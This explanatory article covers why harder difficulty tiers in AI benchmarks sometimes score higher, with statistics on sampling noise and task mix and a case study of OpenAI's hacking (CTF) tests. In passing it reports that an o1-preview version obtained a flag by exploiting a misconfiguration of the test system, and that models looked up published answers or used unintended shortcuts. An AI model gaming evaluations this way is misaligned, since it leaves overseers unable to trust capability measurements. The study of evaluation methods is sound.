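# Difficulty tiers in AI capability benchmarks: why harder tiers sometimes score higher

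## What difficulty labels mean, and how chance and task mix can reverse them

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers, governments and outside testers use to measure what an AI model can do. In benchmarks of hacking, programming and agent work (jobs in which a model takes many steps with software tools), problems are often graded as easy, medium or hard, for example, and testers publish a score for each grade. The scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a programming benchmark that the company used, among other tests, to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its safety policy. Such a level is a capability threshold, meaning a degree of ability at which a developer or government has said that extra safeguards or restrictions apply.

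Scores are usually lower on tasks labeled as harder, but sometimes they are higher. On the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, an agent program called R&D-Agent, running on the model o1-preview, won medals in 8.95% of its attempts at medium-complexity competitions and 18.67% of its attempts at high-complexity ones. These two percentages alone are not enough to determine whether the agent was lucky on a small set, the two grades contain different kinds of competition, or work that takes a person longer was easier for this agent.

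### Terms

A task is one problem in a benchmark, which a grader marks as solved or not solved. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. Models are somewhat random, so testers often make several attempts at the same task. The extra attempts make the estimate for that task more precise, but they don't increase the number of tasks. A tier is a subset of a benchmark's tasks that share a difficulty label. An inversion occurs when a tier labelled harder has a higher score than one labelled easier.

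The success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that succeed, and it matters which. Take a model that solves a task in two attempts out of ten. Its success rate over attempts at that task is 20%, but a tester who counts the task as solved after any success gives full credit. Pass@k puts this second way of counting on a scale: it is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, use the standard estimator. If c of r attempts at a task succeeded, then

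pass@k = 1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Changing k alone in pass@k can reverse the order of tiers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in one tier on any attempt, while in another tier it always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second tier scores higher on single attempts, 40% to 30%. At pass@10, the first tier rises to 97% while the second stays at 40%. Which tier is harder therefore depends on k. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) makes the more general point that difficulty depends on who attempts the task and what counts as success.

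Time limits matter in a similar way, because an agent can fail a task labelled hard by being slow. Buchanan and colleagues studied Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on the command line, and found that more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. When they extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of a 20-point gap between two agent programs running the same model, GPT 5.4, disappeared. Of the 30 tasks labelled hard in version 2.0 of the benchmark, 12 allow fifteen minutes, 10 allow half an hour, and 8 allow an hour or more, according to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026).

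### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label a task's difficulty is to ask an expert how much skill it needs. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, in which expert annotators gave school science questions from a set called ARC an overall rating of 1 (easy), 2 (medium) or 3 (hard). OpenAI made the same type of judgment when it divided capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. CTF challenges are security exercises in which the solver must find a hidden text string in a deliberately vulnerable system.

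Other benchmarks label difficulty by estimated working time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real fault reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen the tasks and asked them to estimate how long an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to understand the problem and write a solution. The developers chose among four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Nobody timed engineers doing the tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that examined the benchmark, the evaluation organisation METR found the estimates too optimistic. Epoch AI also found that they correlate well with the amount of code in the reference solution.

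A designer can also label tasks by their structure. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, puts single mathematical operations in its first tier, short sequences of operations in its second, and whole neural networks in its third. The tier depends on what the task contains, so no one has to judge how hard each task is.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, each with a short factual answer. It sorts the questions into three tiers, which it calls levels, by the number of steps and tools needed to answer them. Tier 1 questions generally need at most one tool, such as a web browser, and no more than five steps. Tier 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Tier 3 has no upper limit on either. The counts come from the route the annotators took to the answer, and Mialon and colleagues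 apply the rules loosely. One published example, which asks for the enrolment figure of a clinical trial on acne patients, is in tier 1 although its annotator listed eight steps.

A model does not have to solve a question the way the annotator did. GPT-4 without web access solved some GAIA questions that the annotators had browsed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised the pieces of information it needed.

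Measured human time is the hardest to collect, because people have to do the tasks. Mialon and colleagues measured it to check GAIA's tier labels. The people who validated the questions took an average of 6.8 minutes in tier 1, 10.5 in tier 2 and 17.7 in tier 3, and they answered 94%, 92% and 87% of the questions correctly. The tiers are therefore in the right order for people.

All of these labels describe how hard a task is for people, or how hard it was designed to be, rather than how hard it is for a model. Sometimes a model does better on the tasks labeled harder. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on small chores that economists give to volunteers in experiments. The models averaged 100% on adding numbers, which economists have traditionally treated as demanding. They struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which people find tedious but easy.

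Tasks labelled hard also seem more likely to be faulty. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, including 19 of the 30 labelled hard and 7 of the 55 labelled medium. In five of the repaired tasks, the share of successful attempts rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old grading code had rejected valid solutions. GAIA showed a similar pattern before release, when only 47% of draft tier 3 questions passed validation unchanged, compared with 75% in tier 1. Such faults usually lower the hard tier's score, so they can hide an inversion as easily as a lenient grader can create one.

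### How chance reverses two tiers

Even when the labels are right and a model is less likely to solve tasks from the harder tier, it can still score higher on that tier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger collection of possible tasks. His formula takes four steps to apply to a single tier.

Let p be the model's chance of solving a given task on one attempt. This chance varies by task, and its average over the whole collection is the tier's true success rate, m.

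1. Over r attempts at one task, the observed share of successes scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/r.
2. The chance p itself varies between tasks. Call the variance of p the between-task variance, B, and call the average of p(1 − p) over tasks the within-task variance, W.
3. The two sources of scatter add up, so the score on one randomly drawn task has variance B + W/r.
4. The tier's score is the average over n independently drawn tasks, which divides the variance by n.

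The result is

variance of the tier's score = B/n + W/(n × r).

The first term is task-sampling noise. The tier contains only a few of the tasks that could have carried its label, and those few may be easier or harder than average. The second term is attempt noise, which arises because the same model gives different results on the same task. Only the second term depends on the number of attempts, r, so running every task a hundred times nearly eliminates attempt noise but does not reduce task-sampling noise.

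When each task is either solved or not, B and W always add up to m(1 − m). With one attempt per task, the variance is therefore m(1 − m)/n, whatever the split between B and W. With more attempts, the variance depends heavily on that split. Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

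Consider an easy tier of 40 tasks with a true success rate of 60%, and a hard tier of 12 tasks with a true success rate of 50%. With one attempt per task, the variance of the gap between the two scores is

0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/12 = 0.0060 + 0.0208 = 0.0268,

and its square root, the standard error of the gap, is 16.4 percentage points. The true gap is only 10 points, or 0.61 standard errors. Under the normal approximation, the chance that a quantity falls more than 0.61 standard errors below its average is about 27%. The hard tier comes out ahead in more than a quarter of such experiments, with nothing wrong anywhere.

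More attempts per task barely reduce the chance of an inversion. If the between-task variance is 0.2 in both tiers, which is roughly what happens when a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others, even unlimited attempts only reduce the variance of the gap to 0.2/40 + 0.2/12 = 0.0217. The chance of an inversion is then still about 25%. The table compares this with other designs, all with true success rates of 60% and 50%.

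| Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the gap | Chance of an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 1 | 16.4 points | 27% |
| 40 | 12 | 5 | 15.1 points | 25% |
| 40 | 12 | unlimited | 14.7 points | 25% |
| unlimited | 12 | 1 | 14.4 points | 24% |
| 26 | 26 | 1 | 13.7 points | 23% |
| 133 | 133 | 1 | 6.1 points | 5% |

As the fourth row shows, even unlimited easy tasks leave the chance of an inversion at 24%, because nearly all the noise comes from the 12 hard ones. Splitting the same 52 tasks evenly does a little better. To bring the chance down to 5% with equal tiers, a tester needs about 133 tasks in each tier with one attempt per task, or about 109 with unlimited attempts (and B still at 0.2).

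How often chance inverts two tiers depends on the size of the true gap between them. If the true success rates were 65% and 35%, tiers of 40 and 12 tasks would invert only about 3% of the time. Chance inversions happen mostly in benchmarks whose neighbouring tiers are similarly difficult for the model being tested.

When two models take the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their scores task by task, which cancels much of the noise from the choice of tasks. This doesn't work for comparing two tiers, because they have no tasks in common. An inversion that appears for ten models is also much weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten took the same 12 hard tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually easy for their tier, every model benefited.

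A benchmark's tasks need not be treated as a random draw if the claim concerns only those tasks. The between-task term then drops out, and enough attempts will settle which tier the model does better on. But people who cite a score on "professional" hacking challenges usually mean to say something about professional hacking in general, and that claim requires the term. If anything, the formula understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks, and Miller found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark, with many questions about each passage, the proper standard error was three times the naive one.

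### How large real tiers are

Few published comparisons between tiers have close to 133 tasks in each tier. The table shows the number of tasks in each tier of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA, along with the tier's standard error, assuming a true success rate of 50% and one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Tier | Tasks | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | under 15 minutes | 194 | 3.6 points |
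| | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 3.1 points |
| | 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 7.7 points |
| | over 4 hours | 3 | 28.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | easy | 4 | 25.0 points |
| | medium | 55 | 6.7 points |
| | hard | 30 | 9.1 points |
| GAIA | tier 1 | 146 | 4.1 points |
| | tier 2 | 245 | 3.2 points |
| | tier 3 | 75 | 5.8 points |

The SWE-bench counts come from *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page by Vals AI, a company that tests models. OpenAI's announcement gives the same count for the two longest bands combined, 45 tasks, but lists 196 in the shortest band, two more than Vals AI. The Terminal-Bench counts come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Both benchmarks are less useful than they once were, because the top model on Vals AI's page solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified, and Terminal-Bench is now on version 4.0, which excludes tasks that the newest models solve every time. Both benchmarks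 are still useful here because their sizes and labels are public.

SWE-bench Verified has almost no tasks in its hardest tier, although OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could when it assembled the set. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has almost none in its easiest tier because its makers dropped easier tasks to keep the benchmark challenging. In a tier of four tasks, one more success raises the score by 25 percentage points.

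Vals AI's results show the effect. Of its 88 entries (each a model with an agent program), 23 scored higher on the three tasks of over four hours than on the 42 tasks of one to four hours. Mistral Large 3 solved 5% of the 42 tasks and one of the three, which the table lists as 33%. Inversions are rare among the three larger tiers. Only four entries did better on tasks of one to four hours than on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and all four solved at least 87% of the shorter tasks. The 23 inversions are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the same three tasks.

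The inversions on GAIA are less extreme. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on its *GAIA Benchmark* page, lists 23 agent runs on 165 public questions, and three of the runs contain an inversion. In one, an agent using o4-mini scored 51.16% on tier 2 and 53.85% on tier 3. The percentages imply that it solved 14 of 26 tier 3 questions. If it had solved 13, it would have scored 50%, below its tier 2 score. The inversion in a run with Claude Opus 4 also depends on a single tier 3 question. In the third run, an agent using GPT-4.1 scored three points higher on tier 2 than on tier 1. With this many questions, chance alone might produce about three inversions in 23 runs, so there is little reason to look for a deeper cause.

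### How task mix reverses two tiers

A tier's task mix is the proportion of different kinds of task within it. If two tiers have different mixes, the harder one can score higher even when every score is exact and chance plays no part.

A hypothetical set of CTF challenges contains cryptography tasks, which require breaking a flawed cipher, and web tasks, which require breaking into a website. A model gets these results.

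| | Cryptography | Web | Whole tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Hard tier | 1 of 5 (20%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Scores on the hard tier are 10 points lower than on the easier tier in both cryptography and web security. Its overall score is still higher, 53% to 47%, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In both tiers, this model scores 50 points higher on web tasks than on cryptography tasks. Web tasks make up one third of the easy tier and two thirds of the hard tier, which raises the hard tier's score by 50 × 1/3, or 16.7 points, relative to the easy tier's. The greater difficulty of the tasks lowers it by 10 points, so the hard tier still scores 6.7 points higher. With these numbers, an inversion would occur whenever the share of web tasks rose by more than 20 percentage points from the easy tier to the hard tier.

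An inversion caused by task mix, unlike one caused by chance, does not go away with more attempts. Adding more tasks in the same proportions makes it more certain to appear. It will recur with every model that is much better at web tasks than at cryptography, and it will vanish for a model that is equally good at both. The hard tier in the example really is easier for this model to score well on, but that does not mean that the tasks were mislabelled or that the model does better as tasks get harder. A tester can distinguish these explanations only by splitting each tier by category, which published results often do not allow.

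Real tiers differ in their mix of tasks. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the category and difficulty of 20 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Software engineering accounts for four of the six hard tasks but only two of the twelve medium ones, which also cover debugging, scientific computing, mathematics, system administration and several other fields. This sample is too small to describe the whole benchmark, but an agent that is especially good at software engineering would have an advantage on these hard tasks, regardless of their difficulty. The full benchmark has 89 tasks in 16 categories, so a breakdown by both category and tier leaves many cells with one task or none. With so few tasks in each cell, it is hard to tell whether a difference between tiers comes from task mix or chance.

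### How well human difficulty predicts model difficulty

The evidence is mixed on whether the tasks that are hard for people are also the ones that are hard for models, and it depends on the kind of task. If the two matched exactly, difficulty labels would need no further justification, and only chance and task mix could make a harder tier score higher.

In an early large study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues compared the errors of several generations of language models from three families with how hard people expected the questions to be. The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but even the larger and more heavily trained models failed some questions that people considered very easy.

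Kordi and colleagues measured the agreement directly. They collected existing results for thousands of openly available models on six sets of questions, with more than 4,300 models for each set, and estimated how hard each question was for the models as a group. Their method, item response theory, comes from school testing. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly is

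1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. No human opinion enters the estimate. As a check, Kordi and colleagues ran newer models that had played no part in the fit, and their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest.

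They then compared these difficulties with human measures, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps, which resembles GAIA's basis for its tiers, had a correlation with model difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The correlation for answer length was 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. A measure that works on one benchmark may fail on another, so anyone who borrows a labelling scheme has to test it again on the new benchmark.

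Two other studies find somewhat more agreement. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics questions and the results of 35 models on 2,000 of them. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance on tasks such as classifying texts and judging their similarity. But *HUME* compared whole tasks, across 19 combinations of task and language, so its result is only weak evidence of whether a person can tell which individual items a model will miss.

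These studies mostly concern short questions. The SWE-bench Verified results, which cover longer programming work, are more encouraging. In nearly all of the 88 entries, the score falls from the shortest band to the second and again to the third, as the developers' time estimates would suggest. This is compatible with weak agreement on single tasks, because an average over many tasks can show a pattern that individual tasks don't follow. *RIDE* also reports a second rank correlation, Kendall's, of 0.25. This implies that for two questions picked at random, the one that people rate harder is also harder for the models only a little more than six times in ten. Agreement at that level will normally put two tiers in the right order over 200 tasks, but often not over a dozen.

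## OpenAI's hacking tests: high-school, collegiate and professional challenges

In 2024, OpenAI published system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, with results for several models on high-school, collegiate and professional capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges. Some models scored higher on the professional challenges than on the collegiate ones. OpenAI offered an explanation, then updated its test method, and this pattern disappeared.

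OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers 172 tasks in four categories: web applications, cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and remote exploitation. Later system cards cover "over a hundred" tasks and add a miscellaneous category. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), also from OpenAI, lists CSAW, SEKAI CTF and Google CTF among the public competitions that supplied the tasks.

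A security expert at OpenAI sorted the tasks by the knowledge and skill each seemed to require. Collegiate and professional tasks must also involve at least two linked steps and cannot be solvable by copying a textbook example. OpenAI waived this rule for the high-school tier in 2024 and did not use that tier in its risk evaluations. Nobody seems to have checked these difficulty labels against how people performed, as Mialon and colleagues did for GAIA. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline and only expected that a security professional could solve most of the tasks.

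The scoring is generous because models get many attempts at each task. GPT-4o had ten and the o1 models had twelve. For the 2025 cards, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per task and reported pass@12. Under the standard formula, a model that solves a task once in 16 attempts earns 75% credit for it, and a model that solves it twice earns 95%. The scores therefore show roughly which tasks a model can solve at all, but give little information about how reliably it solves them. In several cards, OpenAI says it computes pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If this means the best 12 of the 16, a single success would earn full credit.

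### Results by tier

The table draws on four OpenAI system cards: the GPT-4o card; the *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers the early models o1-preview and o1-mini; the December 2024 card for the finished o1; and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). GPT-4o's scores are based on ten attempts per task, and the other models' scores on twelve.

| Model | Card | High-school | Collegiate | Professional | Collegiate and professional |
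|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | inverted |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | inverted |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | inverted |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | inverted |
| o1-preview, new method | December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% | ordered |
| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% | tied |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% | ordered |
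| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% | ordered |

The high-school tier always scores highest. In all four inverted rows, the model solved no collegiate tasks at all.

GPT-4o's inversion depends on one or two solved tasks. In a suite of 172 tasks, one or two successes in the professional tier can round to 1%, but three would round to at least 2%.

OpenAI has not published the size of each tier, though in the September card it describes the professional tier as "much larger" than the collegiate one. Wallace and colleagues give a combined total of 264 for the high-school tasks, the collegiate tasks and a set without labels, but no separate counts. The sizes can't be worked out from the percentages either. In a tier of up to 200 tasks, no whole numbers of solved tasks would produce both o1-preview's 2.5% and o1-mini's 3.9%, so at least one of these scores is not a plain count of solved tasks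 in a shared set. OpenAI does publish tier sizes for an outside company's hacking test, which has 18 easy, 14 medium and 4 hard challenges.

A rough calculation still shows how much the tier sizes matter. Suppose there are 80 professional tasks and 20 collegiate ones, and a model solves only a few of the 100. The table gives the chance that every solved task is professional, in which case the model would score 0% on the collegiate tier and higher on the professional one.

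| Tasks solved | Roughly matches | If the tiers are equally hard | If the odds of solving a collegiate task are twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | o1-preview, near-final | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | o1-mini | 51% | 30% |
| 6 | o1-preview, final | 25% | 9% |

These sizes are enough to explain GPT-4o's inversion, because its only success would probably have been a professional task even if collegiate tasks were clearly easier for it. The final o1-preview's result is harder to attribute to chance, although 9% is not negligible. The four rows together are not stronger evidence, because the models are related and probably faced many of the same tasks.

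### OpenAI's explanation and the change of method

In a footnote to the September card, OpenAI attributed the inversion to the professional tier being much larger and having more diverse tasks. A larger tier gives a weak model more chances to solve at least one task, although it doesn't raise the model's expected success rate. On a small tier, a weak model is likely to score 0%, as in the calculation above.

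The second reason is that professional tasks may cover more kinds of problem, so a few of them may happen to suit the model. OpenAI did not publish scores by category within each tier, so nobody outside the company can test this.

OpenAI also wrote that most of the solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. One task was supposed to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. The expert had to judge how much skill each task required, which is easy to overestimate when everyone knows only the intended solution. GAIA's step counts have the same weakness. Professional tasks may leave more room for shortcuts because they are more elaborate, and this would raise scores in the professional tier. This is conjecture, because OpenAI did not compare the number of shortcuts in the two tiers.

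Some tasks were also broken. In one attempt, a version of o1-preview without the final safety training was given a task whose software had failed to start, but it obtained the flag by exploiting a mistake in how OpenAI had configured the test system. OpenAI does not say which tier this task was in. A broken task normally counts as a failure, so a small tier with several of them could easily score 0%.

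In December, OpenAI reported new o1-preview scores of 25% on collegiate tasks and 16% on professional ones. It wrote that the results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology". The collegiate score rose from zero, the professional score rose by about 9 points from the final September figure, and the high-school score by 7.

OpenAI did not describe the update. It may have repaired or replaced tasks, changed the program that connects the model to its tools, or counted attempts differently. The update changed the collegiate score by far more than the 7.3 points by which the professional score had exceeded it in September. The September scores are therefore poor evidence that o1-preview was better at professional hacking than at collegiate.

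o1-preview scored nine points higher on collegiate tasks than on professional ones, but the finished o1 scored the same on both. o1 scored 12 points lower than o1-preview on collegiate tasks and 3 points lower on professional ones. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If so, a difference in instruction-following, which has little to do with hacking, was enough to erase the gap between the tiers.

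### What OpenAI's error bars leave out

In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI says it calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap and explains where this method falls short. For each task, the bootstrap draws a new set of attempts at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval.

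The attempts vary from draw to draw but the tasks stay the same, so the interval includes attempt noise and leaves out task-sampling noise, the first term in Miller's variance formula. OpenAI acknowledges that this can understate the uncertainty for very small sets of tasks, and that the intervals can also be too narrow when a model has made only a few attempts at a task it nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

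In the extreme case, a tier with no successes, every redraw gives 0%, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This method would therefore have presented the 2024 collegiate scores of 0% as certain. But if a model fails all of 20 randomly chosen tasks, the data are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with its being able to solve up to 14% of such tasks.

OpenAI's caveat refers to pass@1, while its CTF scores are pass@12. Wallace and colleagues apply the same kind of redrawing to pass@12 and warn that it can produce lopsided intervals. For example, if a task has one success in 16 attempts, the standard formula gives a pass@12 of 75%, but many of the redraws contain no success, and the average pass@12 across all the redraws is only 54%. Wallace and colleagues also label their intervals as 95% intervals, but these run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover 90% of the redraws.

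The same uncertainty applies when the harder tier scores lower, as expected. If there were 20 collegiate tasks and 80 professional ones, the standard error of the gap between o3's scores would be about 12 points, more than the 9-point gap. o4-mini's gap is larger, at 14 points, but it took the same tasks, so its result is not independent of o3's. These scores are therefore weak evidence for the difficulty labels, though the labels may well be right.

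### The rebuilt suite and the ranking of models

OpenAI rebuilt the suite in the summer of 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a new version that uses more recent competitions, drops trivial tasks and balances the types of challenge across the tiers. If harder tiers scored higher because they had a different mix of challenges, balancing is the right fix, but OpenAI has not published the mix for either version.

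The new tasks are much harder, and OpenAI warns that scores on them are not comparable with earlier ones. It estimates that models score "roughly 30–50% lower", which could mean a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. o3's 59% on professional tasks would become 30% to 41% if the drop is relative and 9% to 29% if it is in percentage points. Either way, results from after April 2025 cannot be added to the table above as part of the same series.

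OpenAI retested o3 and o4-mini on the new suite to compare them with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. ChatGPT agent did slightly better than the other two on collegiate tasks and slightly worse on high-school and professional ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, reports the highest collegiate score for ChatGPT agent and the highest professional score for o3.

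The ranking of the models therefore depends on the tier, with ChatGPT agent scoring higher on collegiate tasks and o3 on professional ones. OpenAI concluded that the two models differed little in capability, which is reasonable given that the differences are slight and point in opposite directions. Because both models attempted the same tasks, Miller's method of subtracting their scores task by task could test this conclusion properly, but it requires results for each task.

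### Published solutions

All the tasks come from public competitions, and participants often publish their solutions, so a model with web access can find the answer without doing any hacking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found models looking up answers to tasks in Cybench, another public set of CTF challenges. Cybench shares some tasks with OpenAI's own sets, and Wallace and colleagues removed a few from Cybench for that reason.

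For this reason, OpenAI plotted only results without browsing in the o3 and o4-mini card. Wallace and colleagues let their model browse, but blocked websites that carried solutions or source code for the tasks, pages that contained a task's flag, and most pages that contained a task's name. They saw no cheating, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time.

Neither approach removes what a model has already learned from its training data. The model may have memorized a published solution, or enough of one to make a hard task easy. If memorized solutions were more common for professional tasks, models could score higher on those tasks than on easier ones.

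Nobody has shown that the model is more likely to have memorised solutions to the professional challenges. Famous professional competitions may attract more written solutions, which would favour that tier, but teachers reuse school-level challenges for years, which would favour the high-school tier. Testing either idea would require counting the published solutions for each task, or comparing old tasks with ones released after the model's training. The only relevant evidence in the system cards suggests that the model did not rely on memory in one task. It solved that task with a simple shortcut, while the public solution guides show only the advanced technique, so it cannot have copied its solution from them.

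In one case, the tier that benefited from training is known. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, on the high-school, collegiate and unlabelled tasks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) omits this version from its collegiate chart because it had trained on those tasks. On the professional tasks, which it had not trained on, it scored only slightly higher than the original, and the difference was within the error bars. Plotting its scores on both tiers would probably have exaggerated the gap between them. Training on the professional tasks instead could have made it score higher on the professional tier than on the collegiate one.

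### The cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete a multi-step attack. The range in the GPT-5 card has five tasks, which OpenAI calls scenarios, four of them "light" and one "medium". A light task needs either deep skill in one kind of attack with a little linking of steps, or shallow skill in many kinds with more linking. A medium task needs both substantial linking and deep skill in at least one kind of attack.

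OpenAI made 30 attempts per task, giving the model only the goal and basic access. It also tested models with hints that gave a rough plan. The best performer was gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of the GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI suggests that the smaller model beat the larger one because it typically works at greater length.

| Task | Tier | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
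| Simple Privilege Escalation | light | solved twice | solved consistently |
| Basic C2 | light | not solved | solved a few times |
| Azure SSRF | light | not solved | solved a few times |
| Taint Shared Content | light | not solved | not among the reported solves |
| Online Retailer | medium | not solved | solved, for the first time by any model |

With hints, whether the model scored higher on the medium tier than on the light tier depends on the scoring method. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, and Taint Shared Content is treated as unsolved, the model solved 100% of the medium tier and 75% of the light tier. Averaging over attempts could reverse that order. If "consistently" means that the model solved Simple Privilege Escalation in nearly every attempt, that task alone brings the light tier's average to about 25%, and the model would have to solve Online Retailer in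 more than a quarter of its attempts for the medium tier to match the light tier. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of successes for Online Retailer.

The hints may also have changed which task was harder. A medium task is harder than a light one partly because the model has to work out how to link many steps, and a plan does some of that work for it. The difficulty labels describe the tasks without help, so they may not apply once the model has a plan.

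Scores are noisy when successes are rare, even with 30 attempts. ChatGPT agent failed Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 attempts for its own system card, then solved it once in 30 for the GPT-5 card. OpenAI attributes the change to the larger number of attempts. That is plausible, since a model with a one-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time. Pass@12 also magnifies these small counts. One success in 30 attempts gives a score of 40%, and two give 65%.

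More attempts at a single task cannot show how much medium tasks vary. If a model always solves half of all medium tasks and never solves the other half, a medium tier with only one task will give a score of either 0% or 100%.

OpenAI's later results illustrate this. By December 2025 the range had 11 tasks, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) marks each one as a pass if the model solved it at least once in 16 attempts. The three models compared, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, all passed Online Retailer and all failed a newer task, Medium Command and Control. Each model would therefore score 100% on a medium tier containing only Online Retailer and 0% on one containing only the newer task.

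The newer task combines two light tasks, Basic C2 and Simple Privilege Escalation. All three models passed both separately, so the combination was harder than its parts, which is consistent with the labels. All three also passed Taint Shared Content, the light task missing from gpt-5-thinking-mini's reported successes.

Even with 11 tasks, each pass adds about 9 percentage points to the score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking seven, although OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as its most capable deployed model for hacking. Of the three, only GPT-5.2-Codex passed a task called Leaked Token, and it did so in a way the designers had not intended. Such shortcuts were still affecting the results more than a year after OpenAI first reported them.

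### From three tiers to one

OpenAI gradually stopped reporting the easier CTF tiers. It dropped the high-school tier, which had become too easy to be informative about risk, in the August 2025 gpt-oss card. By December it was reporting only the professional CTF tier, explaining that models had become more capable and that it had invested in more rigorous tests. It also used the cyber range and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications.

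There is a good case for the change, because a tier that most models can solve does little to distinguish them, and testers can put the saved effort into harder tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on the professional challenges than any earlier OpenAI model, partly because it could keep working coherently after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. This helps most on long tasks, which an easier tier might not contain.

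But inversions are useful warnings, and a single tier cannot show one. In September 2024, a professional score of 7.3% would have looked unremarkable by itself. The 0% score on supposedly easier tasks showed that something might be wrong with the test. OpenAI could keep this check by continuing to run the collegiate tier, even if it left the scores out of its main charts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability.

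## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: four skill tiers and a scale of human time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It grades its tasks in four tiers, and models score lower on the hardest tier than on the second hardest, as expected. In OpenAI's early results, by contrast, scores were higher on the professional tier than on the easier collegiate tier. AISI also rates tasks on a continuous scale by how long they take a human expert. This removes the need for tiers but has its own problems.

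### Four tiers of skill

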